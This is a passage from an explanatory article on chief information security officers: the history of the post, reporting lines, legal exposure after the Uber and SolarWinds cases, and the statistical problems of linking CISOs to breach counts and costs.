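# Chief information security officers: reporting lines, breach outcomes and personal prosecution

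## The chief information security officer and the questions asked about the post

A chief information security officer (CISO) is responsible for protecting a company's information and the computer systems that hold it. Researchers, regulators and courts have considered two questions about the post. The first is whether companies that have a CISO, or that give the CISO high rank, independence from the IT department or access to the board, suffer fewer or less harmful breaches. The second is what exposes CISOs to personal legal risk. This question became pressing after a US jury convicted Uber's former security chief and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, sued the security chief of the software company SolarWinds.

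The title of chief information security officer (CISO) goes back to a theft at Citicorp, the parent of Citibank. In June 1994 the company discovered that intruders had broken into the system its corporate customers used to move money between accounts and had illegally transferred about $11 million, of which $400,000 was never recovered. According to SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations*, Citicorp's board told the chief executive to find a security executive, and in 1995 the company recruited Steve Katz, who had set up the security department at Morgan Guaranty (now JPMorgan Chase). *First CISO Steve Katz Passes Away* (2023), an obituary from the professional association ISC2, also puts the recruiter's call in early 1995. *The Anatomy of a CISO*, from the security vendor Cisoteria, gives 1994, the year of the theft, but 1995 is better supported. Katz recalled that nobody had used the title before,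 and FS-ISAC (2023), through which financial firms share intelligence about attacks, also calls him the first CISO.

Katz began by visiting Citicorp's 20 biggest customers to tell them what had happened and what the bank was doing about it. Citicorp had appointed its CISO after the breach, and that order of events makes it harder to judge the post by comparing companies with and without one.

### An ordinary week and an incident

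Much of a CISO's job is writing documents and persuading people. ENISA's *European Cybersecurity Skills Framework* (2022), a set of job profiles from the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists among a CISO's tasks writing the security strategy and policies, negotiating the budget, teaching senior managers about threats and reporting risks to them. Another listed task is making sure that senior management approves the organization's cybersecurity risks. On this account, the CISO describes a risk and recommends what to do, and senior management decides whether to accept it.

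In its poll *As a CISO, what are the top 3 tasks*, Gartner asked 410 participants what took up most of an average week. Of these, 58% chose security operations (daily monitoring for attacks and dealing with them), 56% chose writing policies, 50% chose managing vendors and only 35% chose business strategy.

The CISO also explains technical risks to senior management in business terms. Da Silva and Jensen (2022), in *Cyber security is a dark art*, interviewed 15 CISOs and six senior leaders, mostly at multinationals based in the UK. One CISO said that naming a strain of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, "means nothing" to senior management. This CISO instead described how vulnerable the company was, what an attack might cost and what it would cost to reduce the risk. Another said it would be "very easy to mislead" a board, because its members do not know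 enough to check. Directors therefore depend on the CISO's candor, which is partly why a CISO's statements can become a legal matter.

During an incident, the CISO has to make judgments within hours and on partial information. *Cybersecurity Roles and Skills for NIS2 Essential and Important Entities* (Adamos, Di Franco and Leventopoulos, 2025) gives the example of a medium-sized company under NIS2, the EU directive on security and incident reporting in 18 sectors. A systems administrator gets an alert that someone may be copying data out of the network, and calls the CISO. The CISO brings in an outside response firm, and together they trace the alert to a phishing attack, in which a deceptive message tricks an employee into giving an intruder access.

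The CISO must now classify the incident. NIS2 treats an incident as significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the company or considerable damage to others. If this one is significant, the company must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it and a fuller notification, with a first assessment of severity and impact, within 72 hours. A final report is due within a month of that notification. Meanwhile, the CISO briefs senior management, answers the authorities' requests for updates and drafts the reports with the company's legal officer.

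The company in the example hires outsiders for the forensic work, but it cannot hand over the duty to report, and the CISO keeps that task. So a CISO's judgment on the first day may determine whether the authorities hear of a breach at all. However, NIS2 places the legal duty on the company and provides that notifying the authorities does not in itself increase its liability.

### Neighboring posts

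People most often confuse the CISO with the chief information officer (CIO), who runs the company's IT and is the CISO's most common superior. The posts are different, though *An exploration into the requirements and responsibilities of CISO roles* (Sadok and Reid, 2025), a study of 50 British job adverts, treats the two titles as synonyms. The two officers can want opposite things. SecurityWeek describes this conflict as inherent, because the CIO's purpose is to bring in new systems that make the business work better, often at the expense of security.

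A chief security officer (CSO) may have the same job as a CISO or a wider one. TechTarget's *What is a CISO* reserves the title of CSO for a security chief who protects employees and buildings as well as data. Uber's convicted executive held the title of CSO.

A chief privacy officer deals with what personal data the company may lawfully collect and how it may use that data. ENISA puts this work in a separate profile, whose tasks include assessing how new projects affect privacy and handling complaints about the use of personal data. A company with flawless security could still break privacy law by selling personal data it had no right to sell.

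The general counsel is the company's chief lawyer and advises on whether a breach triggers a legal duty to tell regulators, customers or investors. The general counsel represents the company, so a CISO who asks the general counsel about personal legal risk is talking to the company's lawyer, not their own. The interests of the company and the CISO can diverge once an investigation begins.

### Four properties of the post

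The phrase "having a CISO" can cover four separate facts about a company:

- The post exists, so that somebody has security as a distinct job.
- Its holder has executive rank, in the strict sense a place in the top management team, the small group of most senior executives.
- Its holder reports to a given superior, who sets the CISO's goals, pay and budget and can dismiss the CISO. The usual point of dispute is whether this superior should be the CIO or someone outside IT.
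- Its holder has access to the board, meaning that the CISO can inform directors directly, with or without the chief executive in the room.

Many CISOs do not have executive titles, despite the word "chief". IT Brew (2026) reports on a survey of more than 660 CISOs in the United States and Canada by the research group IANS and Artico Search. In 2025, 46% had executive titles, 27% were vice presidents and 27% were directors, which here means a grade of manager, not a board member.

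An invented trucking company, Marlow Freight, shows how the properties come apart. Marlow could organize security in any of these ways:

| Arrangement at Marlow Freight | Separate post | Executive rank | Superior outside IT | Board access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mid-level manager becomes CISO, reports to the CIO and never meets the board | Yes | No | No | No |
| The CISO joins the top management team, but still reports to the CIO and never meets the board | Yes | Yes | No | No |
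| The CISO stays at mid-level and never meets the board, but reports to the chief financial officer | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The CISO stays at mid-level under the CIO, but briefs the board's audit committee every quarter | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Marlow has no CISO; the chief risk officer, an executive who reports to the chief executive and briefs the board, also runs security | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

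The last row is less odd given that a CISO's work is often part of another job, such as the CIO's or a mixed post in risk or technology, as SecureWorld's *CISO Continuity Risk* points out.

Each property might affect breaches in a different way. A separate post gives somebody time to look for weaknesses. Rank may help that person win money in competition with other executives. Reporting to someone outside IT removes the CIO's power to bury a warning about the CIO's own project, and board access lets the security officer bypass any superior. Katz told a story, which SecurityWeek cautions may be apocryphal, in which board access protected him despite a poor reporting line. A CIO to whom he reported threatened to fire him for opposing a new system. Katz answered that the CIO could do so, but only after Katz had spoken to the board and the CIO had explained to it why he had rejected Katz's advice.

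In real companies these properties tend to occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. IANS describes its executive-level CISOs as the ones who engage with the board. A researcher who found fewer breaches at companies with executive CISOs could not tell from that alone whether rank or access to the board was responsible. Measurement is also difficult, because anyone who looked for CISOs only among the top executives named in company filings would record Marlow's first arrangement as a company without a CISO.

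Formal arrangements are also a poor guide to a CISO's influence. Lowry, Sahin and Vance (2022), in *Taking a Seat at the Table*, start from the observation that many boards and executive teams do not regard the CISO as a strategic partner. A CISO may brief such a board every quarter without affecting its decisions.

### Three grounds of responsibility

Suppose thieves steal Marlow's customer records through a server that nobody had updated. Someone might try to hold the CISO responsible for any of three things.

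The first is concealment. A regulator is already investigating Marlow's security when the CISO learns of the theft and arranges to keep it from the regulator. The wrong is the concealment itself, so good defenses would not excuse it. The Uber prosecution was of this type.

The CISO may instead have said something misleading. Months before the theft, the CISO approved a public statement that Marlow updated every server within a week, knowing this was untrue. The dispute would then be about the difference between the statement and the facts, a difference that existed before the theft. The SEC made similar allegations against SolarWinds and its security chief, in a case it later dropped.

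The CISO did not hide or misstate anything, but the server was out of date and the records are gone. Whether it is fair to blame the CISO for the failure now depends on how competently they did the job and whether Marlow had given them the money and authority to do it.

Security chiefs make some of these distinctions themselves. Sounil Yu, CISO of the security company JupiterOne, told SecurityWeek that the SolarWinds case concerned how officers represent themselves before a breach, while the Uber case concerned how they handle events after one. Yu also spoke of "accountability without authority", and of CISOs who leave because they expect to become scapegoats. This complaint is about being blamed for the failure itself, and often about losing a job rather than being fined or convicted.

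Surveys of CISOs' fears can blur the distinction. Help Net Security's *The CISO role keeps getting heavier* cites a 2026 report by the software company Splunk, in which 78% of CISOs were concerned about their own liability for security incidents, up from 56% a year earlier. "Liability for security incidents" could refer to any of the three grounds, and the figures measure worry, not how often cases occur.

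The type of legal proceeding matters as well as the legal ground for it. In a criminal prosecution, the government must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. The Department of Justice prosecutes US federal cases. A conviction can bring prison, probation or a fine, and leaves the defendant with a criminal record.

In a civil case, a regulator such as the SEC generally has to show only that its allegations are more likely true than not. It can seek financial penalties, court orders and a ban on serving as an officer or director of a public company, but it cannot send anyone to prison.

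The ground does not fix the type of proceeding. Deliberately misleading investors, for example, can lead to a civil case, a prosecution or both.

### A young field of research

Academic research on the CISO began late. In 2017 Karanja and Rosso, in *The Chief Information Security Officer*, found little of it, and no consensus among practitioners about the post's basic attributes. In 2025 Zeynep Sahin and Anthony Vance reviewed the academic and practitioner literature in *What do we need to know about the Chief Information Security Officer?* and still called research on CISOs and their problems "nascent". They called for more work on, among other things, how CISOs establish legitimacy among senior executives, what accountability for incidents is appropriate, and why CISOs leave. By comparison, Kratzer and colleagues analyzed 466 papers in their review of research on the CIO, a title only about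 14 years older.

CISOs stay in the post for an average of 26 months, according to Cisoteria's summary of the 2025 review. With terms that short, a CISO may answer for weaknesses that a predecessor left behind, and may leave before a new program has any effect. This makes a statistical link between the CISO in office and the breaches of a given year hard to interpret.

Some of the existing studies are also small and aim to describe the job. Da Silva and Jensen found their interviewees through professional contacts, and the interviewer was a practicing CISO, which may have encouraged frankness but, as they acknowledge, also risked bias. Sadok and Reid used job adverts that their students had found for a course assignment. Such research can show what employers ask for and how CISOs see themselves. Testing whether the post prevents breaches requires breach records from many companies over several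 years, and those records include only breaches that someone detected and disclosed.

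## How breaches are counted, and why more reports can mean better security

Breach records include only breaches that were detected and disclosed, so researchers studying whether a CISO makes a company safer have an incomplete count. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* calls the absence of reliable outcome metrics a "critical blind spot" in US cybersecurity policy, and studies of individual companies have the same problem.

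### Six measures of outcome

Researchers measure how well a company's security has held up in six main ways.

| Measure | Databases that supply it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the company reported any breach in a given year | Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (PRC), whose public archive covers 2005–2018 | Undetected and undisclosed breaches; the difference between one breach and ten |
| How many breaches it reported | Audit Analytics, on US public companies; state attorneys general | Undetected and undisclosed breaches; the difference between a trivial breach and a disastrous one |
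| How severe they were, usually in records or people affected | Audit Analytics; some state attorneys general | Harm that involves no personal data, such as a factory at a standstill |
| How much they cost | Advisen; SAS OpRisk Global Data | Losses that nobody discloses or can price, such as lost trust |
| How quickly the company disclosed them | Attorneys general in eight US states | Whether a delay came from slow detection or slow disclosure |
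| A security rating from outside the company | Bitsight and other rating companies | Weaknesses that do not show from the internet |

Researchers use the PRC archive more than any other public source, but its coverage has changed over time. Avanzi, Tan and colleagues (2023) explain in *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* that PRC took most of its entries from state attorneys general and the federal health department, so the archive grew when a state tightened its rules. In January 2012 California began to require companies to tell its attorney general about any breach affecting more than 500 residents, and the state accounts for almost 10% of the archive. Washington added a similar duty in July 2015. A rise in listed breaches after such a change may come from the law rather than from more intrusions. The archive also has few breaches reported after 2018, which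 could look like an improvement in security.

Reporting thresholds also distort comparisons of severity. Indiana requires companies to tell its attorney general about every breach that affects a state resident, but Washington's requirement starts at 500 residents. Avanzi and colleagues found that 7% of Indiana's published breaches affected more than 500 state residents, compared with 90% of Washington's.

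The databases also disagree on what counts as one breach. In 2017 the travel company Sabre suffered a breach in a reservation system that other companies used. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (PRC) lists it once, under Sabre. The attorneys general list Sabre and the clients that had to report it separately, so a client's CISO could have a breach on record with them but none in the PRC database.

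Cost is also a weak measure of a CISO's performance. RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016) put the cost of a cyber event at 0.4% of a company's revenues. If losses are usually that small, a new CISO would have to be much better than the last one for the difference to show in the accounts.

Outside ratings do not depend on what a company chooses to disclose. The rating company looks for signs visible from the internet, such as exposed services or traffic from infected machines, but it cannot see whether staff would fall for a phishing message. Bitsight's *The Impact of Cyber Security Management Practices* (2023) found a strong relationship between the quality of a company's security practices and the probability of a reported event. Bitsight sells ratings, so it has an interest in that result, and its test still used reported events as the outcome.

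### How much goes unreported

Companies have reasons to keep incidents quiet, including damage to their reputation and the financial loss that follows (Sangari, Dallal and Whitman, 2022, *Modeling Under-Reporting in Cyber Incidents*). Ali and Hicks (2026), in *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*, cite that paper's estimate that only about 3% of incidents become public, with a bias by revenue, industry and type of incident. *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (2018) gives an older industry range of 3% to 30%. When the share is this low, a small change in disclosure has a large effect on the count. A company that disclosed 6% of its incidents instead of 3% would report twice as many breaches, even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

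Incident counts have gaps even when the law requires reporting. The UK's NIS Regulations oblige operators of essential services, such as hospitals and water companies, to report incidents that significantly disrupt those services. Ali and Hicks sent freedom-of-information requests to the authorities that receive these reports and counted 30 cybersecurity incidents for 2024. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority, handled 89 incidents that it classed as significant or highly significant in the year to August 2024.

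Ali and Hicks acknowledge that the two figures are not quite comparable, because the Centre also deals with organizations outside the Regulations and classifies incidents differently. The figure of 30 is also inflated, because five of the reports came from Scottish health bodies and concerned a single breach at one supplier.

When Australia replaced voluntary breach notification with a mandatory scheme, notifications rose by 712% over the previous year, according to a regulator's figure that Avanzi and colleagues cite. Intrusions almost certainly did not grow eightfold in that time, so most of the rise probably came from the new rule. The count later fell by 16% over six months, which the regulator attributed partly to organizations not disclosing ransomware infections, according to *Australia has a cybercrime under-reporting problem*.

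### The detection effect

Avanzi and colleagues use the term "reporting propensity" for the ratio of reported breaches to actual ones. The number in a database is then a simple product:

reported breaches = actual intrusions × reporting propensity

A good CISO may reduce the number of intrusions while increasing the share that are detected and reported. Suppose Marlow Freight, an invented trucking company, suffers 10 intrusions in a year and detects and reports 30% of them, so the databases show 3 breaches. Marlow then closes some weaknesses and installs better monitoring. The next year it suffers 6 intrusions and detects and reports 70%, which makes 4.2 reported breaches on average. Reported breaches have risen by 40% even though intrusions have fallen by 40%.

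This is the detection effect, a rise in reports caused by better detection or disclosure. It does not require an extreme case. If Marlow has 6 intrusions instead of 10, its reports still rise once it detects and reports more than half of them.

Marlow's reform would barely change the yes-or-no measure. If every intrusion has the same independent chance of being reported, the reform raises the probability of at least one report in the year only from 97% to 99.9%.

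Better detection increases the number of breaches reported, so if reports fall after a company improves its monitoring, real intrusions have probably fallen even further. This inference fails if the company has also become less willing to disclose breaches, because hidden and prevented breaches are both absent from the public record.

### Two versions of one study

In *Do the Roles of the CEO and CFO Differ*, Haislip, Lim and Pinsker (2017) asked whether companies report more or fewer breaches when the chief executive (CEO) or chief financial officer (CFO) is an IT expert. They counted executives as experts if they had a degree in computer science, electrical engineering or information systems, or had worked in IT, for instance as a chief information officer (CIO).

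The sample came from US public companies in the S&P 1500 index from 2005 to 2013. It had 9,633 firm-years (one company in one year), and PRC listed a breach in 127 of them. Haislip and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of a reported breach when the others stay the same. They controlled for year, industry and the company's size, profitability, losses, debt, risk of bankruptcy, weaknesses in internal controls, choice of auditor, foreign business, mergers and extraordinary items.

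| Factor | Coefficient | Change in the odds of a reported breach | p-value | Breach years behind the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO with IT expertise | +0.574 | 78% higher | 0.048 | About 12 |
| CFO with IT expertise | −0.813 | 56% lower | 0.063 | About 4 |
| Presence of a CIO | −0.031 | 3% lower | 0.919 | About 19 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the factor and reported breaches were unrelated. By that standard, the CIO made no detectable difference to reported breaches.

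Haislip and colleagues interpreted the higher odds under expert CEOs, and a similar result for board technology committees, as signs of better detection. They interpreted the lower odds under expert CFOs as a sign of better prevention. They had predicted both CEO and CFO results, arguing that a CEO sets the tone for monitoring while a CFO is closer to the controls that keep intruders out. But the data cannot rule out that expert CFOs disclosed less, or that expert CEOs ran companies that intruders broke into more often. Haislip and colleagues concede the second possibility.

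The counts are also small. Expert CEOs led their firms in about 7% of firm-years, so by chance roughly 9 of the 127 breach years would fall under them, and about 12 did. Without the controls, that difference was not statistically significant. For CFOs, the count was about 4 breach years against an expected 7.

The sample described in the paper's introduction, 265 breached companies matched with 265 others, also differs from the one in its results.

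*The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches*, a 2021 journal article by the same three researchers, covers 2005 to 2017. This time companies with expert CEOs had fewer reported breaches, and there was some evidence that the difference was in breaches of consumer information. Companies with expert CFOs still had fewer reported breaches. Companies with a CIO in the top management team had fewer breaches of every type the article examined. These results held up in a matched sample and in tests for whether safer companies are more likely to choose such executives.

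The estimate for CEOs had reversed sign, and the CIO had gone from irrelevant to important. Chance alone may explain the CEO result, because an estimate based on about 12 breach years can easily change sign when four more years of data are added.

A change in the law could have had the same effect. In the early years, expert CEOs may have both prevented more breaches and reported more of those that occurred, and the extra reporting could have offset or even outweighed the prevention in the breach counts. As more states required companies to notify their attorneys general, companies under other CEOs would have had to report a larger share of their breaches. If a company identical to Marlow but without the reform had to report 70% of its 10 intrusions, it would show 7 breaches against the reformed Marlow's 4.2, and the benefit of the reform would be visible. This explanation fits the dates,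 but nobody has tested it on these data.

The mix of companies may matter too. *The Influence of CEO and Board Information Technology Expertise* (2026) suggests that the effectiveness of CEOs and boards in cybersecurity may depend on company size. The later article also centers its argument on the CIO's place in top management, whereas the conference paper used the CIO only as a control.

The 2021 finding deserves more weight because it covers a longer period and better detection would have worked against it. However, it measures reported breaches, so it cannot rule out that some executives disclosed less. Neither version was about CISOs, but studies of CISOs in the top management team that count reported breaches are open to the same competing interpretations.

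### Breaches that lead to appointments

A positive link between security officers and breaches can also arise because some companies hire the officer after a breach, as Citicorp did. The retailer Target hired its first CISO in 2014, after its 2013 breach, according to CIO Dive.

Karanja (2017), in *The role of the chief information security officer*, looked for this pattern in US companies breached between 2009 and 2015. Using content analysis (systematic coding of texts), Karanja found that a number of these companies responded by reorganizing their security strategy and hiring a CISO. Most companies hiring their first CISO had the new officer report to the chief executive or the CIO. Because every company in the sample had been breached, the study cannot show how much more often breached companies appoint a CISO than other companies do.

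Comparing breach rates at companies with and without a CISO can mislead if some companies appoint one because of a breach. Suppose 100 companies have no CISO, and that CISOs have no effect on breaches. In one year, 20 of the companies have a breach, and 10 of those appoint a CISO in response. Of the other 80, 5 appoint one for unrelated reasons. At the end of the year, 15 companies have a CISO, and 10 of them, or 67%, had a breach. Of the 85 without a CISO, 10, or 12%, had a breach. The comparison would wrongly suggest that CISOs make breaches more likely.

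The 2017 regression was vulnerable to this error because it linked each year's breaches to that year's executives. Haislip and colleagues cite earlier research finding that companies that had reported IT-related weaknesses in their controls were more likely to hire an expert CEO afterward.

*Cybersecurity Hiring in Response to Data Breaches* (2021), a Stanford working paper based on job advertisements, found that breached companies significantly increased their demand for cybersecurity workers in the quarters after a breach. They sought public relations staff even sooner, which suggests that managing the news was more urgent.

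A later version of *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* (Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2022) matched breaches in the PRC archive with online job postings collected by the firm Burning Glass. It used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in each company's postings after a breach with the change at companies that had not been breached by then. Breached companies became two percentage points more likely to advertise a cybersecurity job, and the effect was strongest three months after the announcement. The likelihood of advertising legal and public relations jobs rose by a similar amount.

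Bana and colleagues repeated the analysis for breaches of physical records, such as paper files. Cybersecurity postings did not increase after these breaches, so bad publicity alone does not seem to explain the result. Postings show only an intention to hire, and most of the jobs were well below the rank of CISO. Bana and colleagues conclude from the jobs advertised that companies responded mainly by strengthening threat detection and analysis, not prevention. A breach may therefore lead a company to hire staff who then find further breaches, which add to its recorded total.

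Boards also dismiss executives connected with a breach to distance the company from it, according to a blog post from the London School of Economics (LSE). A researcher who looks up a company's CISO at the end of the year may therefore find the successor and link that person to a breach that happened under the predecessor.

Simple statistics can also make security spending look harmful. Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, observe that the available data often show more attacks at companies that invest more in precautions, since companies often invest after a breach. Woods and Böhme, in *SoK*, a review of research on cyber risk, add that companies differ in how attractive they are to attackers and how exposed they are. Once researchers account for threat and exposure, the level of security explains much of the variation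 in which companies are compromised.

### A design that could separate the explanations

A convincing study would follow companies for several years before and after they appointed a CISO and compare them with similar companies that appointed one later. It would also need measures other than the number of reported breaches, because the competing explanations differ mainly in their predictions for those measures.

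| Explanation | Reported breaches | Outside signs of intrusion, such as stolen data for sale | Time from intrusion to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| The CISO prevents breaches | Fall after the appointment | Fall after the appointment | No clear change |
| The CISO detects more breaches | Rise after the appointment | Little change | Shorter |
| The CISO discloses more breaches | Rise after the appointment | Little change | No change |
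| Breaches lead to the appointment | Rise before the appointment | Rise before the appointment | No clear change |

In practice several of these would happen together, so the study would also need CISO appointments that were unrelated to the company's own troubles. Economists look for an instrumental variable, which changes a company's use of a precaution but affects incidents only through that precaution. The discussion-paper version of *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, which uses a survey of Israeli companies, takes its instrument from questions about a cybersecurity directive. A rule that required some companies to appoint a CISO could serve the same purpose.

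A rule used to estimate how governance affects breaches must not also change how breaches are reported, and this condition is easy to break. *Corporate Cybersecurity Governance*, a study of IT experts on boards, uses an instrument based on when states adopted breach disclosure laws. These laws may well have influenced the supply of qualified directors, but they were meant to make companies report more breaches, and reported breaches are the outcome under study.

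Breaches at shared suppliers can be used to study disclosure separately from security. When intruders broke into Sabre's system, its clients faced the same breach, whatever the quality of their own defenses. If clients with a CISO notified the authorities more often or sooner than equally exposed clients without one, the difference would come from how they responded to the breach.

Detection is harder to isolate because a researcher needs to know when the company discovered the intrusion, as well as when it began and when the company reported it. Attorneys general in eight states publish the dates of both the breach and the report, but only Maine's also gave the date of discovery, and Avanzi and colleagues had only three years of discovery dates.

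## Having a security chief, and giving the post executive rank

No published study appears to have followed companies before and after they created the post of CISO and compared their later breaches with those of similar companies without one. Researchers have instead measured what breaches cost at companies with a CISO, how many patents companies file when a CISO sits in top management, and how share prices move when a company announces an appointment. One large study of breach risk includes CISOs in top management, but only to test whether they reduce the effect of the CIO's outside commitments.

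### Breach costs at companies with a CISO

The main figures on having a CISO at all come from the Ponemon Institute, a research organization that has studied the cost of data breaches since 2005 and now publishes its results with IBM. *Data Breaches Less Costly with Strong CISO* (Prince, 2010) reported on an early Ponemon survey, which covered breaches in 2009 in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, France and Germany. When a CISO led the response, each compromised record cost the company 21% less on average. The saving was 45% in Germany and 33% in the United States.

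The survey compared ways of handling a breach, so it did not test whether having a CISO helps. CISOs managed 40% of the US breaches and 36% of the German ones, but some of the other companies may also have had a CISO who was not in charge of the response. Companies may also have left simple breaches to the CISO and given the most damaging ones to the chief executive or the lawyers, in which case the CISOs' breaches would have cost less even if CISOs handled them no better. PGP, an encryption company, commissioned the survey, which recommended encrypting portable devices.

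IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) covers 600 organizations that suffered a breach between March 2024 and February 2025. Ponemon's researchers interviewed people at each one and estimated what it had spent on investigating the breach, notifying people and helping victims, along with fines and lost business. They then looked at 30 factors, one at a time, and calculated how far each moved the cost from the average. These are some of them:

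| Factor | Difference from the average cost of a breach |
|---|---|
| Building security into software development (DevSecOps) | −$227,192 |
| Encryption | −$208,087 |
| Employee training | −$192,266 |
| An outside company that manages security | −$128,087 |
| CISO appointed | −$113,840 |
| Board-level oversight | −$110,772 |
| Shortage of security skills | +$173,400 |
| Breach that came through a supplier | +$227,244 |

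Having a CISO ranked 20th of the 21 factors associated with lower costs. The difference was about 2.6% of that year's average cost of $4.44 million, compared with 21% in 2010. The drop does not necessarily mean that CISOs have become less useful, because the 2010 figure compared the cost per record based on who led the response, while the newer one compares the cost of the whole breach based on whether the organization had appointed a CISO.

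The low rank may also be misleading, because the list compares organizations with the average and not with organizations that lacked the factor. If most of the sample had a CISO, the average for those organizations would have to be close to the overall average. Simple arithmetic gives the gap between organizations with and without a CISO:

gap = difference from the average ÷ share of organizations without a CISO

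The list does not give the share of the sample that had no CISO, so the gap implied by the $113,840 difference is unknown. It would be about $228,000 if half had none and $1.14 million if only a tenth had none.

The list's figures also don't fit well with others in the same report. According to the caption, the differences are measured from an average of $4.88 million, but the average for 2025 was $4.44 million. Organizations that made heavy use of DevSecOps paid $3.89 million on average. That is $550,000 below the 2025 average, a saving more than twice as large as the one in the list. The figure for CISOs is therefore a rough indication at best.

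IBM acknowledges that Ponemon did not draw the sample scientifically, so nobody can calculate margins of error. A difference of 2.6% could therefore easily be noise. IBM also acknowledges that the sample probably leans toward organizations with mature security programs, and that Ponemon did not check whether organizations that declined to take part had different costs.

The 21 savings, each calculated in isolation, add up to about $3.77 million, or 85% of the cost of an average breach. An organization is unlikely to save that much by adopting everything on the list, so the factors must overlap. An organization with a CISO is more likely to encrypt its data and train its staff, so the $113,840 may partly reflect encryption and training. These are part of the CISO's contribution only if the CISO introduced them.

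The newest edition, IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026), put the average cost of a breach at a record $4.99 million, up 12% in a year. It covers 602 breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, according to a law firm's summary, Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). *What the IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report Means* (2026), by the security vendor Cycode, notes that DevSecOps was again associated with the largest saving among 30 factors, now $253,805. IBM's own summary highlights savings from AI and automation and gives no figure for CISOs.

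### Cheaper breaches and fewer breaches

All of these surveys include only organizations that had a breach. They cannot show whether a CISO makes a breach less likely, and that matters because a company's losses depend on both the number of breaches and their cost:

yearly loss = number of breaches × average cost per breach

A CISO who prevents breaches can raise the average cost per breach. Suppose Marlow Freight suffers four breaches a year without a CISO. Three cost $1 million each and one costs $5 million, so the total is $8 million and the average is $2 million. Marlow then hires a CISO who prevents the three small breaches but not the large one. The total falls to $5 million, but the average rises to $5 million, so the CISO would look like a failure in a survey of cost per breach.

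Conversely, a CISO who prevents nothing can bring the average down by discovering small breaches that nobody would otherwise have noticed. IBM's 2025 edition reduced this problem by excluding breaches of fewer than 2,960 records. But it also excluded those of more than 113,620, where a good CISO might make the most difference.

### The missing test of presence

Karanja's work on breached companies is still the closest thing to a direct study of the security chief's post. A better test would also need companies that were not breached.

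Some research on CIOs does make such a comparison, but the results conflict. *The Impact of CIO Characteristics on Data Breaches*, the security company Istari's summary of an academic paper, reports that companies that publicly disclose having a CIO are more likely to be breached. *The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches* found that companies with a CIO in top management had fewer reported breaches.

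The adverse result could arise even if CIOs do not weaken security. Companies that depend heavily on IT have more reason to name a CIO publicly and more for attackers to steal. Companies that disclose more about their executives may also disclose more about their breaches. Both problems would also affect a study of CISOs, perhaps more severely, because a company that fears attack has a particular reason to hire a security chief.

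Survey data could partly solve the disclosure problem, because companies can report incidents in a survey that they never made public, though not incidents they failed to detect. *Prevention or Recovery?* (Lu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) proposes to use 8,352 observations from the UK's Cyber Security Breaches Survey for 2018 to 2021. It separates whether an incident occurred from how long it took to restore normal operations, which would help to distinguish a CISO who prevents incidents from one who mainly handles them well.

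They study the involvement of top management as a whole, and they present hypotheses without results. They expect that involving executives from more parts of the company will mainly prevent incidents, while more intense involvement will mainly speed up recovery. They also pool data from separate yearly surveys, which makes it hard to observe the same company before and after a change.

### A CISO alongside a busy CIO

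The study that comes closest to linking a CISO's rank with breaches is about CIOs. *Asymmetric Learning Effects of Chief Information Officer Outside Board Appointments*, published in *Information Systems Research*, examines what happens when a company's CIO joins another company's board. It uses 17,227 observations from 2005 to 2022, each covering one CIO at one company in one year.

When a CIO joined another company's board, that company became significantly less likely to suffer a breach, but the CIO's home company became significantly more likely to suffer one. The article's explanation is that CIOs on other companies' boards tend to teach the other directors about security and help solve problems, so they share more knowledge than they bring home, while still having a full-time job to do.

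The risk at the CIO's home company rose when the other company paid little attention to cybersecurity or had a history of breaches, presumably because this gave the CIO more work as a director. The other company benefited when the CIO's home company emphasized cybersecurity or had been breached before, possibly because the CIO had learned from the breach.

A CISO in top management at the home company reduced the added risk. This makes sense if the CISO can look after security while the CIO is busy elsewhere. But the result is a moderating effect, meaning that the CISO changes the size of another effect. It does not show that companies with such a CISO have fewer breaches, which would be a main effect. A simple model contains both:

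breach risk = *a* + *b* × outside seat + *c* × CISO + *d* × (outside seat × CISO)

Here "outside seat" is 1 if the CIO sits on another company's board, "CISO" is 1 if there is a CISO in top management, and each is otherwise 0. The finding about CISOs is that *d* is negative. A company thinking of promoting its CISO mainly needs to know the size and sign of *c*, the difference a CISO in top management makes when the CIO has no outside seat.

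Two invented industries show why *d* cannot answer that question. The percentages are each company's chance of a breach in a year.

| Industry | CISO in top management | CIO has no outside seat | CIO has an outside seat | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucking | No | 4% | 7% | 3 points |
| Trucking | Yes | 2% | 3% | 1 point |
| Shipping | No | 4% | 7% | 3 points |
| Shipping | Yes | 6% | 7% | 1 point |

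In both industries the CISO cuts the increase from three points to one, so *d* is −2. But trucking companies with a CISO in top management are always safer than those without, while shipping companies with one are never safer and are at greater risk when the CIO stays at home. A study that reported only the moderating effect would describe the two industries identically.

Even the moderating effect may not be due to the CISO. A company that puts a CISO in top management may also have a larger security team and better procedures, and these could protect it during the CIO's absences whatever the CISO's rank.

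The finding about home companies also seems to conflict with the research that Istari summarizes, in which companies whose CIOs sat on outside boards were less likely to be breached. Both could be true if the best CIOs get the most board invitations. Their companies could be safer than others on average and still become less safe once the CIO joins an outside board. The same research found lower risk under CIOs with previous technology experience or longer tenure as CIO, which is consistent with this, but nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

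### Which companies promote the CISO

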